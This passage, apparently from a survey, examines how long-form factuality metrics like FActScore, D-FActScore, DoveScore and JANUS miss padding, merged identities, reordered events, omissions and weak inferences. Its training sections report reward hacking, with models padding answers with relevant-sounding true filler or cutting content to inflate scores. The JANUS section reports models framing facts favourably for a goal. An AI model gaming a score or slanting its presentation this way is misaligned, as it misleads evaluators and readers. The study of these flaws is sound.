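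Most of these metrics judge a summary as a whole instead of splitting it into atomic facts, so the effect may not be the same size for FActScore. The weakness could still matter there, because an evaluator can use a model like MiniCheck to check individual claims.

The phrases barely changed the scores when Ramprasad and Wallace prompted GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, to rate the summaries. But facts learned in training sometimes skewed its scores. When the researchers altered the source to contradict a well-known fact, the model scored the summary that matched the fact above the one that matched the source in about 3% of cases. With unaltered sources, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases.

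### Training on the score

Training can lead a model to pad biographies in ways that raise their FActScore, even if no one intends it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a program gives each answer a score called the *reward*, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If padding raises the reward, the model will therefore tend to learn to pad.

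Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) ran into this early in their work on *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They asked their model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

They therefore designed a reward with three parts. In the notation used above:

reward = *S*/(*N* + 1) + λ log(1 + *S*) + μ*J*

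The first part is close to precision. The added 1 prevents division by zero and slightly favours longer answers, since one supported claim out of one scores 0.5 and nine out of nine score 0.9. The second part rewards detail, meaning the number of supported claims. The third part, meant to keep answers relevant, uses *J*, which is 1 if a model judge rates the answer above one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count, and an answer in the wrong format gets −1.

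To make training practical, the team cut VeriScore's time per answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with different weights. The results are averages over six sets of questions. "Preferred" is how often GPT-4o, as judge, chose the trained model's answer over the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred (%) |
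|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The model trained on precision and detail has the highest precision in the table and 63% more supported claims than the untrained model, yet its answers did worst with the judge. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. An evaluator who saw only precision and the number of supported claims would have ranked this model first.

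The main model was trained on precision and relevance, with the weight for detail set to zero. Its precision was 23.1 points higher than the untrained model's, and it made 23% more supported claims. Padding can't fully explain the gain, because padding leaves errors in place and the number of unsupported claims fell by half. The model may have replaced some errors with blander statements, but the judge slightly preferred the new answers, which is some evidence against a large loss of quality. No humans checked these results.

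The penalty for irrelevance is still limited in this reward. If the judge currently prefers an answer with 21 supported claims out of 30 to the reference, adding ten supported filler claims raises the first part of the reward by 0.08, less than the 0.1 the model loses if the judge changes its verdict. Adding twenty raises it by 0.13, which is more than the possible loss. An answer that the judge already ranks below the reference doesn't have that 0.1 to lose.

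Training on precision can also make a model say less. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The only factual part of the reward was an estimate of how likely each claim was to be true. On one set of questions, precision rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall, measured as in F1@K, fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. On another set, a model judge preferred the trained model's answers only 15.3% of the time.

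When Li and colleagues also rewarded the model for covering a checklist of supported facts, recall recovered to 68.1% and the judge's preference rose to 65.5%, but precision on the first set reached only 55.2%. Much of the precision achieved with the narrower reward had apparently come from leaving things out.

*Only Say What You Know* used the three-part reward as a baseline for its own method, with less success than the paper that introduced the reward. On Llama-3.1-8B, average F1@K rose from 61.5 to 68.0, but precision barely changed, from 62.9% to 63.0%. F1@K fell slightly on two smaller Qwen models and rose by 1.7 points on a larger one. These results suggest that the original 23-point gain depends on the set-up, but they don't show that it was wrong, because *Only Say What You Know* had first trained its Llama model to reason before answering, so the starting points differ.

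### Five methods on one base model

Amatya and colleagues compared five ways of training models to be more factual: the three-part reward, KnowRL, FAITH, FLAME and FactAlign. The last two train on answers that an evaluator has already scored. The original papers used different models, questions and metrics, so their results couldn't show which method worked best. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B with each method and tested the resulting models on biographies, general fact-seeking instructions and two sets of short questions.

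None of the methods substantially improved on the untrained model. Apart from a gain that was an artefact of FAITH's very short answers, the only statistically significant gain came from the three-part reward. With irrelevant claims filtered out, the model trained with this reward had an F1@K of 0.342 on biographies, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model. Even this gain was no longer significant when *K* changed from 20 to 23.

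This is weak evidence against the three-part reward itself. The team trained for 400 steps, about 11% of the original run, and a full run might have done much better. They also adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and trained each method only once, on a fairly small model. In a separate test closer to the original set-up, but with the same short training, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on the instructions.

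The findings about filler depend less on the length of training. A language model labelled each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the question, and the team recalculated precision without the irrelevant ones. The table leaves out FAITH, whose answers are too short to compare.

| Model | Biographies, all claims (%) | Biographies, filtered (%) | Instructions, all claims (%) | Instructions, filtered (%) |
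|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1 | 28.3 | 61.8 | 49.1 |
| FLAME | 33.8 | 29.4 | 62.1 | 50.0 |
| FactAlign | 34.3 | 28.4 | 59.8 | 48.4 |
| KnowRL | 28.1 | 23.7 | 58.2 | 47.1 |
| Three-part reward | 34.2 | 30.1 | 62.4 | 47.1 |

Filtering lowers precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on the instructions. On the instructions, it also moves the three-part reward from first place to joint last.

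The team found filler claims in 36% of the biographies from the model trained on the three-part reward, and called this *reward hacking*, raising the reward in a way its designers did not intend. But 36% is the lowest rate among the methods that give long answers, and the highest is 46%. Applying the filter also lowers the untrained model's precision, and on biographies the drop is larger than for any trained model. So the evidence does not show that this short training run made the model pad more.

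The reward favors padding, since average reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography. When prompted about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information on him, then described what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The first part of the reward gave this answer 0.93 out of 1. A plain admission of ignorance would have scored 0 because it contains no claims.

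The filter also makes mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The true drop in precision is therefore probably smaller than the table shows. SAFE's relevance step had a similar problem.

Changing the evaluation affected the scores more than training did. Replacing the judge for the short questions changed up to a third of the verdicts on one set. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web results lowered the untrained model's precision from 35.1% to 14.0%, and put FLAME and the three-part reward ahead of the untrained model instead of just behind it.

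The choice of *K* also changed the scores, but not the order of the models. When *K* rose from 5 to 29, the untrained model's F1@K on the same biographies fell from 0.442 to 0.331, and the other models' scores fell too.

The reproduction also includes one improvement that refusals, brevity and padding can't easily explain. When the team tested the released FactAlign model instead of their own retrained version, it made about as many claims per answer as its base model (45.2 compared with 46.0), but supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. Like Min and colleagues, Amatya and colleagues recommend publishing claim counts and refusal rates with every score, which would let readers recognise this pattern. Readers would also need a measure of relevance, because a model that swapped difficult claims for easy ones could produce the same counts.

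## Can a text mislead when every fact in it is true?

True facts can combine into something false. Meta's Llama 2 13B wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that gave his year of birth as 1936 and his year of death as 1970. Wikipedia has pages on two men with that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and a man known for American football who died in 1970. The biography describes a man who never existed, but its FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports every fact in it.

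Chiang and Lee (2024) use this example in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* to question an assumption behind FActScore and similar metrics, that a text is true if all its claims are true. The assumption holds only if each claim can be understood on its own. Readers use the surrounding sentences to work out whom a claim is about, which event came first and what caused what. A verifier that checks one claim at a time can't tell whether readers will work these things out correctly.

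### Two people in one biography

Chiang and Lee's own metric, D-FActScore, checks together all the facts that seem to be about the same person:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the text into atomic facts, as in FActScore.
2. It sorts the facts into groups. Two facts belong in the same group if a reader with no other knowledge might think they describe the same individual.
3. The evaluator finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group.
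4. The verifier checks every fact in the group against that page only.

D-FActScore = facts supported by their own group's page / all facts

One of the test biographies is about John Hemming, a historian and explorer born in 1935. Partway through, it credits him with a place at Clapham Grammar School and a physics degree from Oxford, which belong to two other John Hemmings. FActScore gives the biography 100%. D-FActScore puts all the facts in one group, because nothing in the text suggests more than one man. The explorer's page doesn't support the facts about the other two, so the score falls to 71%.

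Writing about several people is fine if readers can tell them apart. Another biography describes Joseph F. Smith, a president of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and then introduces a Pennsylvania politician with the same name. Its facts fall into two groups, each with its own page, and it scores 87% on both metrics.

To see how often models merge people with the same name into one, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia. They gave each model five passages found by searching for the name and asked for a biography based only on those passages. Freelancers then scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

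| Model | FActScore (%) | D-FActScore (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 |

The paper's summary gives a gap of over 10% for four open models, but only Llama 2 13B has a gap that large in the detailed results. The other three had gaps of between 2 and 9 points in an automatic test on all 500 names. These gaps are probably too small, because the automatic version found smaller gaps than the freelancers did when both scored the same biographies.

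The two metrics also rank the models differently. Llama beats Tulu by 2.9 points on FActScore but loses by 4.8 on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which makes each fact easy to support, while Tulu copied less but was better at distinguishing people with the same name.

These models are obsolete, but newer systems have made similar mistakes. A First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a December 2025 concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after an AI-generated Google search summary contained a false claim that he had been convicted of serious sex-related crimes. According to Godin, in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler*, the information was about another person, from Newfoundland. One case can't show how common such mistakes are.

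Chiang and Lee note that their metric, D-FActScore, covers only mistaken identity. As an example of another problem, they give the statement that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but one does not explain the other. D-FActScore can't detect this because it doesn't check how facts are related.

### True events in the wrong order

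A writer can also suggest a false cause without using a word like "because". Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, illustrate this with two versions of a story. In the true one, Mike hit Amy, they broke up, and Amy went to the movies with John. The false one puts the trip to the movies first, so it seems to be the reason Mike hit her. Both contain the same three atomic facts, and FActScore would give both 100%.

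Zheng and colleagues built a test called MontageLie from such stories. The name refers to montage in film, where an editor creates a new meaning by rearranging real scenes. The test has 1,303 instances, each based on a long summary of a book or television episode. They made the false versions in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini lists the events of the summary in the order in which they happened.
2. A program shuffles the list.
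3. GPT-4o-mini writes a new text from the shuffled list, adding one event at a time. Its instructions say that each new event happens after the earlier ones.

The difficulty depends on what share of the event pairs are reversed. Amy's story has three pairs, and moving the movies to the start reverses two of them, or 67%. A story with ten events has 45 pairs. At the easiest of the four levels, 80% to 90% of pairs are reversed, or 36 to 40 pairs. At the hardest, called extreme, 5% to 15% are reversed, or 3 to 6 pairs, so moving a single event four places is enough.

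GPT-4o-mini also rewrote each true and false text with a different narrative technique, keeping its meaning. A true story may use flashbacks, so an evaluator can't succeed by rejecting every text that tells events out of order. Annotators found that nearly all of the 200 false texts they examined kept the events intact but changed the story's meaning.

### How well evaluators detect the false versions

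Zheng and colleagues report results as *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the chance that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen true text above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. On a scale of 0 to 100, guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. Suppose two true texts score 0.9 and 0.7, and two false ones score 0.8 and 0.6. The true text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 75. Subtracting 0.3 from every score would leave the AUC unchanged, so an evaluator can be too strict overall and still have a high AUC.

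| Evaluator | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| ROUGE-1 | 53.92 | 54.06 | 53.77 | 54.11 | 53.96 |
| AlignScore | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen3 32B, whole text | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |

FActScore does no better than guessing in this test. It ran on GPT-4o-mini, which averaged 64.23 when it judged whole texts. The model could therefore detect some of the false stories, but not after they had been split into facts. Its whole-text score is still poor, since it preferred the false text in more than a third of pairs.

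An evaluator can score slightly above 50 without detecting the wrong order. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, yet it scores 54, presumably because the false texts also differ a little in wording. AlignScore, which checks one sentence at a time, might score 56.63 for a similar reason, since its results are just as good when very few events are out of place. GPT-4o-mini's results get worse as the changes become subtler, as one would expect if it is responding to the order.

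### DoveScore

Zheng and colleagues' own metric, DoveScore, also checks the order of events. It splits a text into descriptions (Amy is beautiful) and events (Mike hit her). The verifier checks each one against the source, then checks whether the events are in the right order. DoveScore combines the results into one weighted precision score. The false version of Amy's story would pass the checks of individual facts but lose points for the order of events.

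DoveScore's average AUC is 65.25. That is 8.6 points above AlignScore, the best existing metric that checks a text piece by piece, but only 1 point above GPT-4o-mini judging the whole text. At the extreme level, DoveScore does worse than GPT-4o-mini. Its main advantage over a whole-text judge is that it can show an editor which fact or sequence is wrong.

Checking the order of events also doesn't show what caused them. Suppose the bus report says that the city raised fares in March and that passenger numbers fell in April. Both facts are true and in the right order, so DoveScore would detect no error, but readers will probably blame the fares even if the real cause was a drivers' strike.

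Another option is to turn the links between facts into claims of their own. *VeriFact* (2025) points out that splitters often lose how sentences are related in time and cause. If the splitter also extracted "Amy went to the movies with John before Mike hit her", an ordinary verifier could reject it. In *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead connect distant facts in a graph through the people, things and conditions they share, so the verifier can check them together. They report better results than existing methods. Neither approach helps much with the fares, because the report never says that they caused the fall.

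### Would stronger judges do better?

The whole-text judges in the MontageLie test were small or are now old. Among the Qwen3 models, average AUC rose from 50.90 with 1.7 billion parameters to 63.49 with 32 billion. Today's best models would probably score much higher than 64.23. A better verifier would not help FActScore in the same way, because it would still receive the same true facts from both versions.

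Later studies of related tasks give some reason for optimism about detecting false links. In *C2-Faith* (2026), model judges looked for steps in a chain of reasoning that didn't follow from the earlier ones. GPT-4.1 detected 82.7% of the faulty steps, with a false-alarm rate of 11.4%. But all three judges, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, gave too much credit to chains with missing steps.

True statements can also mislead the models that read them. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models questions they could answer correctly without help, along with a true statement that didn't apply to the case. On average, this led them to a particular wrong answer 29% of the time. One older model, OLMo-2-13B, raised the average considerably with a rate of 73%, while the others ranged from 16% to 26%. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models were more easily misled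 by selected true information than ordinary models were. In both studies, though, the models were answering questions or interpreting events, which is harder than judging a text that can be compared with its source.

### Selective omission

Amy's story can also mislead when its events are in the correct order. If the writer leaves out that Mike hit her, readers learn only that she and Mike broke up and that she went to the movies with John. Every fact is still true, and DoveScore would find the events in the right order. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses the term *paltering* for literally true statements that are meant to mislead, but readers can be misled in the same way when nobody intends it.

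Human fact-checkers take omissions into account. According to *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact rates a statement "true" only if it is accurate and nothing significant is missing, and "half true" if it is partly accurate but leaves out important details. FActScore does not check whether anything significant is missing.

Suppose the research for the bus report turned up six important facts. Three favour the electric buses: they cost less to run, make less noise and produce no exhaust fumes. Three count against them: their range falls in January, the depot needs a new power supply, and spare parts take eight weeks to arrive. A slanted report includes all three advantages but only the delay for spare parts. Another report of the same length includes two facts from each side.

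| Report | Factual precision | Factual recall | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six facts | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Three for, one against | 100% | 67% | 0.67 |
| Two for, two against | 100% | 67% | 0 |

Precision doesn't detect the omissions. F1@K doesn't either if *K* is 4, since all three reports then get full marks. Factual recall shows that two facts are missing but can't distinguish the slanted report from the balanced one.

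*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measures this kind of slant with a selection score, which is the share of favourable facts that a text includes minus the share of unfavourable ones. The slanted report scores 3/3 − 1/3, or 0.67. But a score of 0 doesn't guarantee a fair report, because the score weights every fact equally. If the balanced report left out the January range, it could still lead the council to buy buses that can't finish their routes.

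Giannouris and colleagues used this score to test whether models leave out inconvenient facts when doing so would serve a goal. Each of their 160 scenarios has six facts, three on each side of a decision. A model summarises them once as a neutral adviser and once for an institution with a goal, such as persuading people to invest. Because the facts are the same both times, any difference must come from how the model presents them.

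Omission hardly changed. GPT-5.4 showed no shift in the selection score, and the largest shift for any model was 0.03, equivalent to one fact in about every eleven summaries. The models changed the presentation more. With thinking mode on, DeepSeek v4 became about 17 percentage points more likely to put a favourable fact before an unfavourable one. All twelve model configurations also described the facts in more favourable language, for example by turning a maximum cost of $8,900 into "just $8,900", which a verifier would accept because the number is right.

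This is reassuring about deliberate omission in short summaries, but less so in deep research reports. Leaving out one of six facts makes an obvious gap, but a deep research system chooses from hundreds of pages, and the reader doesn't get a list of what it found.

To detect omissions in such a report, an evaluator needs something to compare it with. Zhan and colleagues used the record of what the system read to find information that its report left out. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) starts from the source document to find what a summary omits. For news, *Latent Causal Void* (2026) compares an article with other coverage from the same time and reconstructs the missing facts. These comparisons can find only what the other material contains, so if the system never read about the January range, the record of its reading won't reveal the gap.

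A model judge could also look for omissions directly, but the evidence so far is mixed. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested models on factually correct news previews that could mislead because they lacked background. Even large general models missed many misleading previews. Reasoning models caught more but also raised more false alarms over harmless differences. Once the missing background was known, rewriting the headline to include it often solved the problem.

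## What becomes of an inference when a report is split into facts?

*ANALYSISBANK* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an analyst's commentary on JPMorgan's quarterly results as an example of how financial experts draw insights from figures. JPMorgan's investment banking fees were 47% lower than a year earlier. The analyst noted that another commentator had expected a fall of more than 50%, and that investment banking revenue at a rival, Citi, was down 64%. The analyst concluded that JPMorgan may have taken market share from its competitors.

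In simplified form, it makes four statements:

1. JPMorgan's investment banking fees fell 47%.
2. A commentator had expected a fall of more than 50%.
3. Citi's investment banking revenue fell 64%.
4. So JPMorgan may have gained market share.

Anyone can look up the three figures. The last statement is an inferential claim, and a fact-by-fact metric can do several things with it:

- *Drop it.* The splitter treats it as opinion or speculation and extracts only the figures.
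- *Detach it.* The splitter keeps "JPMorgan may have gained market share" but loses the "so", and with it the link to the figures.
- *Reject it.* The verifier finds no source that states it and marks it as unsupported.
- *Accept it.* The verifier counts it as one more supported fact.

The verifier still accepts or rejects a detached conclusion. The table assumes that the evidence supports all three figures and that *K* is 10 for F1@K.

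| Text and outcome | Supported claims | Precision | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures only | 3 of 3 | 100% | 0.46 |
| Figures and conclusion, conclusion dropped | 3 of 3 | 100% | 0.46 |
| Figures and conclusion, conclusion rejected (detached or not) | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0.43 |
| Figures and conclusion, conclusion accepted (detached or not) | 4 of 4 | 100% | 0.57 |
| Figures and "JPMorgan is a bank" | 4 of 4 | 100% | 0.57 |

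On factual precision, the passage with the conclusion can at best match the bare list of figures, because the list already scores 100%. If a longer list contained an error, adding an accepted conclusion would raise its score, for example from nine supported claims out of ten (90%) to ten out of eleven (91%). But a filler claim such as "JPMorgan is a bank" would raise it just as much.

F1@K does reward the accepted conclusion, raising the score from 0.46 for the figures alone to 0.57. But adding the trivial fact that JPMorgan is a bank also gives 0.57, at almost no risk. If the verifier has a 60% chance of accepting the conclusion, adding it gives an expected score of only 0.51, so a writer with room for one more sentence can expect a higher score from the trivial fact.

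Detaching the conclusion doesn't change this arithmetic, but the score no longer covers whether the conclusion follows. Beating the forecast has no bearing on market share, since it only means that the results were better than one commentator feared. A report that left out Citi and argued "JPMorgan beat the forecast, so it may have gained market share" would contain a bad inference. Once the sentence is split and the "so" is gone, the metric can pass both parts, as it can with the facts about Tokyo and Mount Fuji.

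### How the published instructions treat it

FActScore prompts a model to split the text into "independent facts", one sentence at a time. If the conclusion has a sentence to itself, the splitter's input doesn't include the figures behind it. The verifier then checks the conclusion against passages from a single Wikipedia page, and a page about JPMorgan is unlikely to include Citi's revenue. FActScore would therefore probably separate the conclusion from its figures and then mark it as unsupported.

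In the original study, Min and colleagues gave the human checkers more helpful instructions than they gave the software, asking them to read each fact in the context of its sentence. If a text says that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry while at the Sorbonne, the fact that she was at the Sorbonne counts as supported only if she was there when she won. The checkers could also make small inferences, such as working out someone's age at death from two dates. Even so, 16% of the disagreements between them concerned facts that Wikipedia doesn't state but makes very likely. An inference about market share takes more steps than working out an age at death, so people would probably disagree about it more often.

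SAFE would also tend to separate the conclusion from its reasons, but its web search might find an article about JPMorgan's market share. It could then accept the conclusion even if the article didn't give the report's reasons.

VeriScore is more likely to drop the conclusion, because its prompt excludes hypotheticals and opinions. One worked example in the prompt quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett as saying "you can't get your youth back", then adds that NBA history might have been different if he had been able to use his talents elsewhere. The splitter is supposed to keep only the quotation. The bank example is less clear, because "may have gained" is a guess about what did happen, not about what could have happened, so a model following the prompt might keep the conclusion or drop it.

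Claimify, the splitter by Metropolitansky and Larson, also removes interpretations added by the writer. In one example, John emphasised the support he had received from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". The point about mentorship is a checkable claim about what John said if he made it, but Claimify treats it as unverifiable if the writer added it. When the context doesn't show who made the point, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including the part about the executives.

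Splitters can discard a lot of text. To train a cheaper splitter, Song and colleagues had GPT-4 extract claims from sentences in web pages, Wikipedia articles, forum posts and model answers. GPT-4 found no verifiable claim in 32% of the 99,592 sentences in the final set. The share was about 48% before the team removed half of these sentences at random. Some of the texts were short stories and personal anecdotes, so the share for research reports should be lower. The figures also don't show how many inferences were lost, because they don't separate inferences from advice or small talk, and they don't count what is lost from sentences like the one about Garnett, where the splitter keeps a fact and drops the reasoning.

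Some newer evaluators of whole reports have similar rules. *Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explores a document collection and writes reports on what it finds, and a method for scoring them. The scoring prompt calls for claims that contain specific facts, such as numbers, dates and names, and excludes "opinions, general statements, or vague assertions". If the conclusion about market share is extracted, a model judge compares it with each cited page separately. The judge may accept a reasonable inference from several pieces of information, but only if they are all on the same page. If the report cites JPMorgan's results for one figure and Citi's for the other, the judge is never given both sources together.

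A claim earns 1 point if at least one cited page fully supports it, 0.5 if the best page supports it partially, 0.3 if it has no citation, and 0 if no cited page supports it. Assuming full marks for the three figures, the passage about JPMorgan would get one of these scores:

- 87.5% if the judge finds partial support for the conclusion
- 82.5% if the writer gives no citation for it
- 75% if the judge finds no support on the cited pages

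A report that gave only the figures would score 100%. The writer could compare the two banks without losing points by citing a news article that makes the comparison, but only if such an article exists.

Nomad also checks its findings before writing them up. In one run, it concluded that hiring more health and care workers would create jobs, help women and young people, and reduce automation's effect on labour's share of national income. The verifier checked five supporting facts, including a shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030 and an estimate that each health job supports 3.4 others. It labelled the effect on labour's share "still inferential" and in need of economic modelling, then passed the finding with 8 out of 10. This note is more useful than a bare verdict because it shows the reader which step lacks evidence. Still, the verifier mostly checked the supporting facts and left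 the hardest part of the conclusion open.

### Can verifiers judge an inference?

Even if a splitter keeps the conclusion together with its reasons, the verifier has to be able to judge them. High scores on the usual tests of verifiers are weak evidence that it can. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, studied LLMAggreFact, a benchmark that combines nine datasets of claims and documents. They had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning for about 30,400 examples, and kept the 24,100 in which its verdict matched the dataset's label. After reading 1,000 examples, they distinguished six kinds of reasoning:

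- matching the claim to a passage with the same content
- interpreting nuance or implication
- noticing that the document lacks the necessary evidence
- combining several pieces of information
- noticing that the claim is broader or narrower than the evidence
- checking a sequence of steps

Matching was by far the most common. Combining information was much rarer overall, although about half of the cases in one dataset of news summaries required it. Checking a sequence of steps made up at most about 0.9% of any dataset.

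Rao and Callison-Burch show what a verifier that relies on matching can miss. Given a document that puts the boiling point of water at 212°F, the verifier MiniCheck-7B rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C. A smaller model that they had trained to write out its reasoning accepted the claim, though its reasoning first equated 100°C with 100°F before giving the right conversion.

On scientific claims, 41% of the smaller model's errors came from excessive caution, as it rejected claims unless the document explicitly stated every part of them. Such a verifier would reject the conclusion about market share even if the document gave both banks' figures. On mathematical claims, the most common problem was arithmetic. The model rejected the claim that Janet makes $18 a day at the farmers' market, although the document contained the numbers needed to calculate this. Today's strongest models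 would rarely make such mistakes, but using them to check every claim in a long report can be expensive, which gives evaluators a reason to use small verifiers.

The study may understate how much difficult reasoning the benchmark contains, because it kept only the examples that GPT-4o-mini got right. This excluded about a fifth of the examples, which may well have been the hardest. The exact proportions are also uncertain. The paper counts 27,988 instances of matching, which is more than the number of examples, so either some examples count more than once or the number is wrong. The main finding is still plausible: a high score on this benchmark mostly shows that a verifier can find a relevant passage and match a claim to it.

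Links between facts can be hard for people to check too. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Three people checked the claim against search results and did not agree at all.

Further searching doesn't always settle such cases. Song and colleagues investigated by hand 15 claims that search extracts had left open, though not all of them were inferences. Two were too vague to check. Reading the full web page confirmed one, more searching produced weak evidence against another, and the remaining 11 stayed open.

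Checking even a short claim from a book summary can require a lot of reasoning. For *FABLES* (2024), Kim, Chang and colleagues had people check atomic claims from AI-written summaries of whole books and give their evidence and reasoning for each label. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude 3 beats OpenAI's GPT-4 at text summarization*, the share of faithful claims ranged from 70% for Mixtral to 90% for Claude 3 Opus. These models are long out of date, but the kinds of errors they made are still relevant. Most of the unfaithful claims concerned events, characters and relationships, and refuting them usually took indirect reasoning. None of the automatic verifiers the team tried agreed closely with the human readers.

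Such errors are hard to catch because splitting a summary into atomic facts shortens the claims without reducing the evidence needed to judge them. For example, a summary of a novel might include the claim that a woman forgave her brother. No sentence in the novel directly contradicts this, but she returns his letters unopened in chapter 12 and cuts him out of her will in chapter 30. A verifier that retrieves five passages about forgiveness could miss both chapters.

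In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues built a test from claims of this sort. It has 1,001 pairs of almost identical statements about 67 recent novels, with one true and one false statement in each pair. People who had read the books wrote the statements, and the largest share of the pairs requires reasoning over the entire book.

### An inference is also a claim

Defenders of fact-by-fact evaluation can rightly reply that "JPMorgan may have gained market share" is a claim about the world, and that the formula for factual precision doesn't require a source to state it outright. A verifier that searches repeatedly and reads whole documents, like the one in *DeepFact*, could gather the evidence and test the inference.

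It might even improve on the analyst's argument. Citi is only one competitor, and because JPMorgan's fees fell by 47%, its market share rose only if fees across the whole market fell by more than that. If the market shrank by 60%, JPMorgan's share is 0.53/0.40, or about 1.33 times what it was. If the market shrank by only 40%, its share is 0.53/0.60, or about 0.88 times what it was, even though it did better than Citi. A verifier that found the industry total could determine whether JPMorgan lost share, in which case the report would deserve a lower score.

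The words "may have" make the claim harder to judge. Taken literally, it holds unless the evidence rules out a gain, so a lenient verifier could accept it on very little evidence. A stricter one might require evidence that a gain is likely. Subbiah, Mishra and colleagues, in *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, argue that people can reasonably disagree about whether a source supports such a claim, depending on whether they accept the inference, and that forcing a yes-or-no label makes evaluation less reliable. Instead, they have a language model rewrite ambiguous claims and measure how much it changes them. In the bank example, "JPMorgan's fees fell by a smaller percentage than Citi's revenue" would be a safe rewrite, but it would remove the conclusion about market share. A writer trying to score well on this measure might therefore stop drawing such conclusions.

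A good enough verifier can therefore check whether the evidence supports an inference, but factual precision would still count all supported inferences equally. The same figures also imply that Citi's percentage fall was 17 points larger than JPMorgan's. That inference is correct and easy to check, and including it would add as much to the score as the conclusion about market share, although a shareholder would probably learn less from it. Jia and colleagues use a model judge to score analytical quality and originality separately from factuality.

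A report could easily score lower than an equally sound but less original one. If ten newspapers have already reported that JPMorgan gained market share, a verifier will find support for the claim at once. If the claim is new, the verifier has to combine the evidence itself, which gives it more chances to make a mistake.

Checking inferences also doesn't show whether the report addresses the right question. A shareholder deciding whether to sell may care more about whether the fees will recover than about which bank lost least in a shrinking market. A report could get every inference about market share right without mentioning a recovery, and the verifier would have no claim to reject.

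## Do reports with accurate facts also contain better analysis?

If systems that get their facts right also tend to reason well, factual precision could be a rough sign of good analysis, even though it doesn't measure analysis. To test this, researchers need to score analysis separately and compare the two scores on the same texts.

### Counting insights

Yang and colleagues, who supplied the JPMorgan example, built such a measure for financial reports. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, skips standard parts such as the executive summary, extracts the claims from the rest, and counts the inference steps, or *hops*, behind each claim. A claim that restates a figure from the source has one hop. "JPMorgan may have gained market share" has more, because the writer has to find the figures, compare the banks and work out what the difference implies.

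Each claim gets one of four labels:

- *Factual*: the claim restates a number or fact from the source. All one-hop claims get this label automatically.
- *Standard*: a competent analyst would routinely make this claim from the data, for example by splitting a fall in revenue into changes in volume and price.
- *Generic*: the claim would fit any report of this type.
- *Novel*: the claim combines conditions, identifies a cause or projects a consequence in a way that is specific to the data and that the source does not state.

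The three scores follow from these labels and counts:

insight rate = novel claims / all claims

analysis rate = (novel claims + standard claims) / all claims

reasoning depth = average number of hops per claim

If the model counts three hops for the conclusion about JPMorgan and labels it novel, one of the four statements is novel, so the insight rate is 25%. The reasoning depth is (1 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4, or 1.5. Replacing the conclusion with "JPMorgan is a bank" lowers the insight rate to 0 and the depth to 1, but F1@K can stay the same.

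The insight rate is still a share, so a writer can raise it by deleting claims that aren't insights. Cutting two of the three figures would double it to 50%, although the conclusion would lose its support. A novel claim also counts toward the rate even if it is wrong.

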